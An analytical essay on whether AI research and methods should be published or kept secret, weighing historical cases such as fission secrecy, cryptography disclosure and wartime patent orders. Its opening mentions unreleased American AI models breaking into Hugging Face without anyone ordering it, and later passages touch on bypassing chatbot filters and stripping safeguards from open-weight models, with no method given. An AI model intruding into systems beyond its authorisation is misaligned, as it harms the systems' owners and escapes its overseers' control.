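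The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In the summer of 2026, unreleased American models broke into Hugging Face although nobody had ordered the attack. If such a model broke into a Chinese government network, Beijing might take it for deliberate sabotage, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. To be believed, Washington might have to explain what the model was and how it got in. That would reveal a capability that Washington had no duty to disclose and that American hospitals and software companies might not yet know about.

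## The case against restricting publication

A government can't make a rival state reveal its breakthroughs, but it can influence what laboratories at home publish. Restricting publication is attractive because attackers can't copy a method that nobody has described. Opponents argue that defenders learn from published attacks, that secrecy slows whoever practises it, that open research makes surprises less likely, and that gradual exposure gives society time to adapt. These four arguments rest on different evidence and don't all support publishing the same things.

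### Defenders learn from published attacks

A flaw in a system exists before anyone writes about it. If attackers will probably find it anyway, and defenders can repair it once they understand it, then keeping it secret mostly delays the repair.

In *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes learning this from his own mistake. Around 1990 he worked out an attack on the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns internet names into the numeric addresses computers use. A DNS server keeps copies of recent answers to save time. Bellovin found a way to plant a false answer among those copies, so that other computers would mistake an attacker's machine for one they trusted.

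Bellovin decided not to publish his paper. He gave it to trusted colleagues and to CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security problems, and they no doubt passed it on. Attackers eventually began using the technique it described. He then published the paper in 1995 and concluded that the delay had mainly hindered the development of countermeasures.

He doesn't know how the attackers got the idea. Someone may have shared the paper carelessly, a hacker may have stolen it, or the attackers may have rediscovered the method. If they rediscovered it, secrecy could not have protected anyone for long. If a copy leaked, telling nobody might have protected people for longer, so the case would be a stronger argument against sharing a secret with a small circle than against secrecy itself.

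It is also one man's judgement of his own decision, and attacks might have started years earlier if he had published in 1990. His view is still plausible because the repair was so slow. Engineers published the first standard for digitally signed DNS answers in 1997, and the top level of the directory began using signatures only in 2010. A repair that takes this long needs to start early, but under the exposure model it also gives attackers the longest time to use a published method.

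Differential cryptanalysis is a second example. If IBM had published the technique immediately, the Japanese designers of FEAL could have tested their cipher against it before release.

Publication can also force a system's owner to fix a flaw they would rather leave alone. Bellovin says that companies too often respond to a private report by denying the flaw, questioning the finder's competence or using the law to suppress the report. Many fix the flaw only because the finder has published it or threatens to.

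Cryptographers have a related rule. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy learns how it works, so only the key needs to be secret. An army can replace a lost key the same day, but if it depends on a secret design and loses that, it has to replace its equipment and retrain its clerks. Specialists criticize reliance on a hidden design as "security by obscurity".

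Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this debate to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a good design can make it harder to attack, since an attacker must first find out how it works. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it creates false confidence and keeps out people who might have noticed a mistake.

NIST's public competitions for new encryption show the benefit of letting outside researchers examine a design. In July 2022 a post-quantum candidate called SIKE advanced to the fourth round. Within weeks two researchers in Belgium published an attack that broke a version of it in about an hour on a single processor core. An agency that had designed SIKE in secret might have put it into service without finding the flaw.

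A published attack can also convince people that a risk is real when warnings have not. Companies and governments used to release "anonymised" records of people's searches, film ratings and medical treatment. Experts had doubts early on, but as Hall and colleagues recount, the organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers showed they could identify people in the data. That work also led to better mathematical tools for protecting privacy.

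Kerckhoffs's rule, that a system should stay secure even when its design is known, applies well to the defences of an AI system. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent is a poor one if it works only while its design is secret. The rule does not apply well to methods for making models more capable, because Kerckhoffs was writing about the system an army has to protect. A better way to train a model is not a flaw in anyone's system, so publishing it gives a defender such as a hospital nothing specific to repair.

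Hall and colleagues also note that a software flaw usually has an obvious owner to notify, while a flaw in an AI model may concern its developer, the owners of its training data and the people the data describe. They recognise too that some people fear wide access to AI could threaten human survival, a worry that doesn't arise in ordinary computer security. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe add that much of what AI could harm can't be patched the way software can.

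Security researchers usually tell the developer about a flaw privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. Keeping the details private gets harder as the number of defenders who need them grows. In 2011 a US agency asked scientists to withhold details of an experiment that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Ron Fouchier, one of the scientists, replied that public health officials needed the details to know which mutations to watch for. He listed more than 100 organisations and about 1,000 experts who should have them.

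If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten recipients and nearly 100% with a thousand. Fouchier, who described this difficulty, was not a neutral judge because he wanted to publish his own paper, but the difficulty is real. He also pointed out that amateurs could not repeat his experiment in a garage, which would make publishing it safer than publishing a software attack that anyone can run from a laptop.

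### Secrecy slows the side that practises it

Secrecy may slow the people who practise it more than it slows attackers. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) made this claim about military technology in *The Weapon of Openness*. He took his title from Niels Bohr, who had called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Teller (1987) cited the same remark in *Secrecy in Science*, although he had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, one of the most secret projects of its time.

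Kantrowitz accepted that openness gives adversaries useful information. He thought the open society gained more, because technology advances by trying ideas and discarding the bad ones, and secrecy interferes with both. A person with an unusual idea normally has to win support outside an organisation before anyone inside will listen, which is hardly possible if the project is secret. Bad ideas also survive longer in secret projects. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassment, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people have a reason to protect. A critic in open science can attack a cherished error in a journal, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight, which the more powerful side usually wins.

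Google DeepMind may be an example in AI. If it did hold back unflattering results about Google's models, it lost some outside criticism that could have improved those models.

Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts an organisation, because people learn to use it to hide waste and advance their careers. He accepted, however, that secrecy is a good short-term tactic, because the corruption takes time to spread. A new organisation that recruits people from an open culture in an emergency can use secrecy effectively for a while, as American scientists did in the Second World War.

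Kantrowitz accepted some secrecy. His main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. An attacker might defeat it with decoys, and Kantrowitz agreed that American decoy designs should stay secret. He wanted separate, unclassified research into the science of decoys so that outsiders could judge whether the plan made sense.

The essay has very little evidence for such a large claim. Kantrowitz observed that technology developed fastest in the most open countries during the industrial revolution, but those countries also differed from others in wealth, law and other ways. Critics in a later online discussion noted that private companies develop most of their products in secret without obviously decaying. The NSA and the big defence contractors have kept secrets for decades, and it is hard to show that they were much worse at their work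 in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The NSA was more than twenty years old when IBM discovered that the agency already knew about differential cryptanalysis.

Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends largely on whether its harm grows over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secrecy brings an advantage worth 20 units a year, and that its harm starts at zero and rises by 2 units each year. After ten years, the yearly harm begins to exceed the yearly advantage, and after twenty, the total harm equals the total advantage. But if the harm stays at 5 units a year, secrecy is worthwhile for as long as the advantage lasts. Kantrowitz's argument requires the harm to grow, and nobody has measured whether it does.

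The leading AI companies are young, and many of their senior researchers trained in universities that expected them to publish. By Kantrowitz's account, they resemble the wartime organisations, where secrecy did little harm at first. Their results so far would therefore be a poor guide to how they will perform after another decade of secrecy.

The evidence is better for the narrower claim that secrecy holds back inventions that build on the hidden ones. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies more than 11,000 patent applications that the US Patent Office ordered into secrecy during the Second World War. The orders affected about one in 25 applications filed during the war, in fields from radar to synthetic rubber. Inventors under an order could not receive a patent until the office lifted it, and could go to prison for disclosing the invention. The office lifted nearly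 all the orders on 30 November 1945, after the war ended.

Gross tested whether patents kept secret for longer received fewer later citations. The secret patents had a common release date, so an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. He compared each year's secret patents with other patents from the same field and year, then checked whether the difference in citations varied with the length of secrecy. Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would mislead, because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year.

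Among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than secret patents from 1940. The gap appeared in citing patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work without ending it. The effect was strongest on whether a patent got its first one or two citations, and Gross could not detect it among highly cited patents. Patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that the secret patents' military subject matter explains the result.

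Small firms that received many secrecy orders often stopped patenting in the affected fields until at least 1960. In its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, the chemical company Du Pont listed about a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents, but almost none of those from secret patents.

The orders did keep the technology hidden. New technical words from secret patents were no more common than other new words in patents and books until 1945, when their use jumped. The study can't show whether this slowed Germany or Japan, so it measures only one side of the trade-off Kantrowitz described. The orders also took away patent rights and sales, which probably explains some of what happened to the small firms.

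The most useful reply to the argument is that Gross himself found no detectable effect on later citations for firms that had wartime research contracts. Those firms could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted suppliers, so sharing among a vetted group may have avoided much of the harm. But the government was also their customer, which could explain the result just as well.

Secrecy can also help a company without helping its country. The wartime secrecy in the study hurt American inventors who might have built on someone else's work, while a large firm could benefit when its rivals learned less. A six-month embargo at Google DeepMind could help Google and still slow American AI research. A company's willingness to keep secrets is therefore weak evidence that secrecy is good for its country.

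Public-key encryption suggests how much secrecy can limit the development of an idea. James Ellis, who had the idea first, while working at GCHQ, later told Whitfield Diffie, "You did more with it than we did", according to Bellovin. Faster computers explain part of the difference, but academic researchers also found uses for the new mathematics far beyond exchanging keys and signing messages.

### An open field knows what is possible

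If public researchers work near the frontier, a rival's secret project will often find things that the public already knows or soon will. Officials could then read journals to learn roughly what the rival can do.

Kantrowitz found support for this in an objection from Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA. Inman had warned that open research by a handful of mathematicians would show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz reasoned that if foreign agencies would miss techniques that a small public group could find, American agencies might miss some too. Open research would then give early warning of what an adversary might be able to break.

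The NSA tried to restrain that research anyway. Under a voluntary system, researchers could send in their papers and the agency could ask them not to publish. Bellovin judges that the effort did not even slow the field, and that the country was better off as a result. In the 1990s, for example, criminals copied the identities of mobile phones to make anonymous calls, and civilian cryptography later stopped such attacks.

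Open cryptography has a weaker record of warning about secret breakthroughs, since public researchers took years to match GCHQ and IBM. This was partly because there was hardly an open field in the early 1970s. But the field was well established by the 1980s, and public researchers still didn't find differential cryptanalysis until 1990.

Secrecy can also be easier to notice in an open field. American physicists stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed, concluded that the Americans and British were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Bellovin calls this arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to pursue a bomb. That may be too strong, since Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941. But Flyorov could draw his conclusion only because physicists normally published. If AI laboratories routinely withhold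 most of their work, outsiders will learn very little from a sudden silence about one subject.

This argument is hardest to defend for advances that require huge resources. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, gave one reason for optimism in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: important ideas in AI have needed surprisingly little computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the current boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. By Sutskever's account, no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64, a number that a university could afford.

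Patel replied that researchers had learned how important the transformer was only by testing it with more and more computing power. He asked how a company with 50 ideas could tell which was the next transformer without the resources of the largest laboratories. Sutskever thought his own company had enough resources to do so, but it had raised $3 billion, which no university department has.

Even when researchers publish their methods, outsiders may not know which ones work at full scale. Suppose there are 50 promising published ideas, only one of which works, and a full-scale test of each costs $100 million. A company could spend $5 billion testing them all and find it, while everyone else could read all 50 papers and not know that anything had changed. The company would have a secret capability built on a public method, and publishing more methods would not have prevented it.

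The argument that published research can warn defenders is strongest in fields such as cryptography, where one person can sometimes check an important result on an ordinary computer. It is weaker for very large AI models, because only a few companies can afford to test a method at full scale, and they would have to disclose their results to warn defenders. The argument also weakens as more laboratories stop publishing, because public research then falls further behind the frontier.

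### Gradual exposure lets society adapt

People may prepare better for powerful AI if they encounter it in small steps. OpenAI has made this case for years, calling its approach *iterative deployment*. It releases a series of improving systems and learns from how people use each one. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition lets people and institutions understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

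OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, explains that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. That expectation was a reason to practise for the jump by treating even weak systems with great caution, and OpenAI gives its withholding of GPT-2 in 2019 as an example. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, releasing each system makes later ones safer, because developers learn how people misuse AI and what the next system will need.

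Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, disputed this history. As The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports, he pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already a form of iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also argued that the new account biased the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His first point is clearly right, since the GPT-2 release shows that a company can introduce people to AI gradually and still delay each step when it is unsure of the risks.

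OpenAI itself allows for some delay. It says that if a model's risks ever become unacceptable, it might give access only to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. But OpenAI earns money by releasing models, so it has a financial reason to believe that release improves safety, though the belief may be correct.

Sutskever's view is more interesting because the argument goes against his own plan. He founded Safe Superintelligence to build superintelligence directly, without selling weaker products along the way, which would spare the company the competitive "rat race" and its bad trade-offs. In the interview with Patel, he said that over the past year he had come to value deploying AI "incrementally and in advance" more. He said this might affect the company's plans, but didn't commit to it.

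His reason was that people, including most AI researchers, can't imagine systems that don't exist yet. Someone who reads an essay about what AI will do may find it interesting and carry on as before. Seeing an AI do what the essay describes is "incomparable". He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, governments and the public would want to act, and the companies would become much more "paranoid" about safety.

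Patel offered a different reason, that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He could think of no other engineering field in which thinking alone had produced most of the improvement in safety. The comparison works for failures that stay small. Investigators can learn from a plane crash while thousands of other planes fly safely, but an AI failure that disabled hospitals across a country would cause severe harm even if people learned from it.

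Exposure to AI can also mislead people about what it can do. Sutskever said that current AI doesn't feel powerful because it makes mistakes. A hospital manager who has seen a chatbot invent a reference may conclude that AI is no threat to the hospital's network, even though a different model may already be very good at breaking into networks. People learn most about the capabilities they use, and few people use AI to attack software.

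A long series of products prepares people for the next breakthrough only if the products stay reasonably close in capability to the models the developers keep private. If Mills's sources are right that the companies already have "far more powerful" private models, the next public release could be a large jump even if it arrives on schedule.

Even a strong argument for gradual exposure mostly supports releasing products rather than publishing research. Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT without knowing how OpenAI trained it. In the same interview where Sutskever insisted on showing people AI, he declined to explain his ideas for training it, saying that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail".

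| What the developer makes public | What outsiders learn | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| A product, with the method withheld | What the system can do in practice | Who uses it, which safeguards apply, whether to withdraw it |
| The method, with no product | How to build such a system, if they can afford to | Almost nothing |
| Both | Both | The product, but not copies that others build |

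A published method helps adaptation indirectly, because other developers can build competing systems and researchers can study why those systems fail. But the method can't be withdrawn after something goes wrong. A company that discovers criminals using its product can close their accounts, though this won't stop anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

### What would have to be public

Together the four arguments make a good case against long or blanket restrictions on research. The person who imposes secrecy may never see the harm it does, such as an invention that nobody built or an error that no outsider could correct. The arguments also give laboratories a strong reason to disclose capabilities, since people can't adapt to a system they have never heard of.

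These arguments are less helpful in deciding whether to publish a particular method, because each supports sharing different information. Repairing a system requires the details of its flaws. Anticipating a rival requires knowledge of promising methods and how well they work at full scale. Adapting to AI mainly requires experience of what it can do. Only the argument about follow-on research depends directly on sharing methods, and even then, sharing them with a large vetted group might be enough. A laboratory could release a model, report its full-scale test results and publish the flaws it found in other people's software without explaining how it trained the model.

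None of these arguments justifies publishing every method. Suppose a researcher finds a cheap way to remove the safeguards from open-weight models that millions of people have already downloaded. Nobody can repair those copies. The researcher could tell the public that the safeguards no longer work and give the details privately to the few developers who need them for their next models. Publishing the instructions as well would mostly help people who want to remove the safeguards.

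## The case for restricting publication

Anyone can read a published attack, and supporters of restriction argue that attackers can often make better use of AI research than defenders can. They also argue that a developer with a secure lead has time to be careful, and that it loses that lead if it publishes its methods.

### Who gains more from a published result

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list the factors that determine whether publishing a result helps attackers or defenders more. They consider only deliberate misuse, so a result that helps attackers more might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

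Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. Publication would add little if attackers could discover it themselves or get it from another group that had. Researchers also often say that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every laboratory could use it. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

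Publication helps attackers only if they can use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and skill. Even defensive research can help attackers, since forgers can learn what to avoid from a paper on how to spot machine-written text.

People gain most from a publication when they are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose that of 100 groups that want to misuse a technique, five could discover it alone, ten more could build it from a paper, and another 45 could run finished code. Publishing the paper would raise the number of capable groups from 5 to 15, and adding the code would raise it to 60. A hostile state may well be among the five that could discover the technique alone, but the other 55 groups could not use it without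 the paper or the code.

Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new and brings more people to work on a fix, and if an effective fix exists and can reach everyone who needs it. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and owners around the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Publishing blueprints for enriching uranium is even worse, because it helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour build a better bunker.

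Nearly all these factors favor disclosing software flaws. Attackers can often find the flaws unaided, programmers can often write a complete patch within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of computers. After OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, critics applied the same reasoning to the model. Two students who rebuilt it complained that OpenAI was delaying release for several months, when security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

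Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison fails because misuse of AI often exploits how people deal with each other. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices would help, but someone would have to monitor calls. If one call in 100,000 is fake and the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every fake call. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector.

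"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concludes that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. It gives no count of cases, and its examples date from a time when the main worries were fake text and fake voices. Models such as Mythos now find weaknesses in software, which patches can fix. The paper's factors for judging whether publication helps attackers or defenders more have therefore held up better than its conclusion.

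### Three AI results with different answers

The factors give different advice for different kinds of AI research. The three cases below are invented.

| | A way past a chatbot's filter | A recipe for a more persuasive model | A better training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Probably soon | A few would | Leading developers might |
| Who could use it once published? | Almost anyone | Anyone able to retrain an open-weight model | Developers with many chips, then users of their models |
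| Is there a fix? | Yes | Only a partial one | There is no single flaw to fix |
| Can the fix spread? | Yes, in one update | Slowly, from person to person | Not applicable |

The filter flaw is like an ordinary software flaw. If the company runs the chatbot on its own computers, it can fix the flaw for every user at once, so the researcher should tell the company privately and publish after the fix. If the model is open-weight, the company can't fix the copies people already have, and the case for publishing is much weaker.

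A model trained with the persuasion recipe might change the political views of one listener in ten. Teachers and officials could warn people about it, but people who grow suspicious of every argument will also reject honest ones. To defend themselves, people need to know how well the method works, and the recipe itself would add little. A social media company might need the details to build a detector, but such companies employ many AI researchers, who might discover the method themselves. If they didn't, the researcher who found it could tell the company privately.

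The training method is the hardest case because it makes every use of AI cheaper, including defence. Hospitals can benefit without publication, by buying better products from security companies, but criminals benefit when someone uses the method to train an open-weight model. Open-weight models already trail closed ones by only a few months, so withholding the method may gain little time if others are close to finding it.

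Researchers can also misjudge a result by looking only at its first version. Some people objected to holding back GPT-2 because, they argued, nobody could steer its text well enough for propaganda. Later models began to overcome this weakness by accepting instructions such as a headline. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the line of research a paper belongs to, including what others are likely to build from it.

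### Physicists and fission, 1939 to 1942

The most famous attempt by scientists to withhold their own research concerned nuclear fission. A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split releases enough neutrons, they can split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the attempt from letters and interviews.

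Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. When he heard of the discovery of fission in January 1939, he urged Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep further work secret. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and replied, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might agree to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they did. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

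Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then persuaded Fermi to have the journal delay publication. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Journals would still accept papers and record who was first, but would delay printing them. Laboratories in the US, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Leading British physicists agreed to help, and so did Niels Bohr, although he doubted it would work.

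The French refused. Joliot disliked secrecy in science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away. The plan seemed to come from two refugees with little standing, so the team expected other laboratories to publish first and win the credit. That could have cost the team the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The team also doubted that private copies would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union, and had seen an American news report that seemed to give the secret away already. Szilard explained that the report was about a different and harmless group of neutrons, but Joliot still decided to publish.

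His laboratory's refusal ended an agreement that most of the others were ready to join. The team's next paper appeared on 22 April and estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most Americans did not. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could turn common uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. The next month two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't noticed the connection with fission, published the first step of that process. Carl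 Friedrich von Weizsäcker described a similar route to the German army in July, so withholding Turner's paper kept the general idea from Germany for only about two months.

The Berkeley paper alarmed physicists as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organise a lasting system of review. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which released the harmless ones and circulated the rest among a small group. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled what Americans published about fission, without any government involvement.

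### What the graphite secret achieved

One withheld result later became famous as a secret that might have stopped Hitler from getting a reactor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that the carbon in graphite absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, also asked him to.

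In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme turned to heavy water but never obtained enough. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this story and recalculate the wartime results with modern data. The figures below measure how readily each material captures neutrons.

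| Material | Capture, in millibarns |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon, modern value | 3.15 |
| Pure carbon, according to Anderson and Fermi in 1940 | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon, according to Bothe in 1941 | 7.5 |
| The German graphite that Bothe tested, corrected | 7.7 |
| The best American graphite of 1942, corrected | 4.1 |
| The most a reactor could tolerate, by a German estimate | 7.8 |

Bothe was badly wrong about pure carbon but roughly right about the graphite he could get. That graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and was nearly five times as impure overall as the best American graphite. A reactor made from it would have been impractically large. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in spring 1941. The army knew about the boron when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but thought making purer carbon was practically impossible.

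Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind. The Americans found unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and gave graphite the highest wartime priority. Even Fermi's accurate 1940 figure was largely a lucky result of experimental errors, and the Americans got 4.9 when they repeated the measurement in 1942.

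Park and colleagues have the stronger case. They rely on the wartime reports and physics that others can check, while the older story depends heavily on Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German programme who blamed Bothe after the war. Publication would probably not have given Germany a working graphite reactor, but Bothe could have learned from it that his figure for carbon's absorption was too high, a year before the army made its decision. Two of Joliot's colleagues, who had escaped to England, also overestimated the absorption, but allied scientists eventually checked their work against Fermi's, which Bothe could not do. Withholding a result can therefore leave a rival's mistake uncorrected, though a rival that lacks the materials may gain little from the correction.

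### The silence that Flyorov noticed

The same censorship alerted the Soviet Union. In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron hitting it. American physicists did not respond, and a Soviet physicist quoted on a bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books, later said that this helped convince his country that the Americans were building a bomb. Flyorov then found that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme.

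Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. Bellovin called Flyorov's inference arguably crucial, but a reviewer of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1995, doubted that the letter would have been enough by itself. Soviet spies had also obtained the Maud Report, in which a British committee judged a bomb feasible. The Wilson Center, which publishes translated Soviet documents, credits both scientists and spies with prompting the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, feared that the British had planted the spies' documents. Flyorov's inference did not depend on those documents, so it may have made them easier to believe.

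To see how much such a silence can reveal, suppose Flyorov thought there was a 20% chance of a secret American project. Suppose also that the journals would fall silent 90% of the time if there were a project and 10% of the time if there were not. Their silence should then raise his estimate to 69%. If they would have been silent 80% of the time without a project, his estimate should rise only to 22%.

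A laboratory that usually publishes but withholds its most dangerous work may show rivals where to look. If it withholds work on many subjects, the dangerous results are harder to pick out, but other researchers lose access to much more of its work.

### A closer race leaves less room for caution

Shevlane and Dafoe don't discuss how publication affects competition between developers. Bostrom argues that if every developer has the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them will then be close to the lead when someone is about to build superintelligent AI, and he argues that a developer that takes precautions could lose too much ground to its rivals.

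A developer might need enough of a lead over its competitors to pause for safety work. Bostrom imagines a case in which making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work, which can start only when the rest of the system is complete. A developer nine months ahead can do the work and still finish first. If publishing its methods has cut the lead to three months, a less careful competitor will overtake it.

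A developer might also need to accept a weaker system for the sake of safety. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead over its competitors can choose the safe version.

Publication could also increase the number of competitors near the lead by letting laboratories with plenty of chips but fewer good ideas catch up. More competitors make it more likely that at least one will be willing to proceed without safeguards. If each has an independent 10% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten. Bostrom adds that researchers will probably share much of their safety work anyway, so greater openness would mostly speed up other AI work.

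The argument assumes that the leader will use its lead to work on safety, but it could instead use it to get further ahead. Bostrom also acknowledges that openness makes a small group less likely to take all the benefits of advanced AI. He thinks one company is more likely to gain a large advantage from a secret algorithm than from owning most of the world's computing power. So the secrecy that gives a careful developer time to pause also makes a secret breakthrough more likely.

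### Proposals to protect algorithmic secrets

Recent proposals try to protect a lead by guarding *algorithmic secrets*, the methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. These secrets include training recipes, ways of choosing data, and knowledge of which experiments failed. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the leading American laboratories guarded them poorly. By his estimate, stealing them could help a rival as much as having ten times the computing power, or more. He wanted the laboratories to adopt government-style security, including strict staff vetting and isolated computer systems.

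These secrets matter most to a rival that is short of chips. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third every year. A rival that neither learned nor discovered any of these methods for 18 months would need about five times as many chips as the leader to get the same result. US restrictions on chip sales to China would accomplish much less if Chinese developers could read or steal the methods.

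Ideas are harder to guard than models. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of protection for a model's weights, the strongest meant to stop the most capable states. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte at one byte each, so a company can slow theft by limiting how much data leaves its network. A ten-page description of an idea takes up about 30 kilobytes, and a researcher could remember the main points.

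Protecting ideas means controlling what staff know and share. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could learn about or discuss certain new projects. The US government's AI Action Plan, published the same month, told defence and intelligence agencies to help developers guard against hackers and disloyal staff. It also encouraged companies to release open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not necessarily the training method.

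The law does little to keep methods secret. Prosecutors can charge employees who steal trade secrets, as they did with a Google engineer in 2024, but US export controls generally exempt published research. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. Restriction therefore depends largely on companies choosing to keep their methods secret, which they already have commercial reasons to do.

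### Answering the objection from surprise

A laboratory can withhold a method and still announce the capability, which addresses opponents' objection that restriction will leave defenders surprised. For example, it could report how many people its persuasive model convinced without explaining how it trained the model. In the earlier example of a 12-month defence, announcing the capability and withholding the method removed all the exposure. Bostrom favours a similar partial openness, in which outsiders can help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

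Publication also doesn't make a rival reveal its own work. An American paper on training may help a Chinese laboratory that has a hidden model, but an American hospital won't learn about the model from that paper. Kantrowitz was right that open research can give early warning by showing that something is possible, but a government can learn the same thing from unpublished research, as the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis.

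Announcing a capability can itself do harm. Stalin authorised a crash programme immediately after the US bombed Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. Soviet scientists had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work, but they also had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, so nobody can say how much time the first advantage alone saved them.

These replies work only if laboratories separate secrecy about methods from secrecy about capabilities, and in practice the first tends to lead to the second. Sometimes one fact reveals both a capability and the method behind it. Fermi's figure for carbon showed that a graphite reactor might be possible and also which material to use. OpenAI's competitors could likewise infer from the release of o1-preview that longer reasoning was worth trying. A laboratory that badly wants to protect such a method has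 a reason to hide the result as well.

Secrecy rules can also keep information from people who need it. The German army circulated its nuclear reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's boron measurements, which helped explain his own result. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov, who led the bomb project, could read the reports from British spies but couldn't share them with his scientists. An AI company with similar rules might stop staff who discover a new kind of attack from warning the people who maintain the vulnerable software. It could also use the rules to hide embarrassing results, as former researchers said Google DeepMind did.

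A company can keep its methods secret and still publish its test results, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 and wanted people to use it. A company has less reason to publish test results for an internal model, so defenders may not learn about the model's capabilities unless the company has a separate duty to disclose them.

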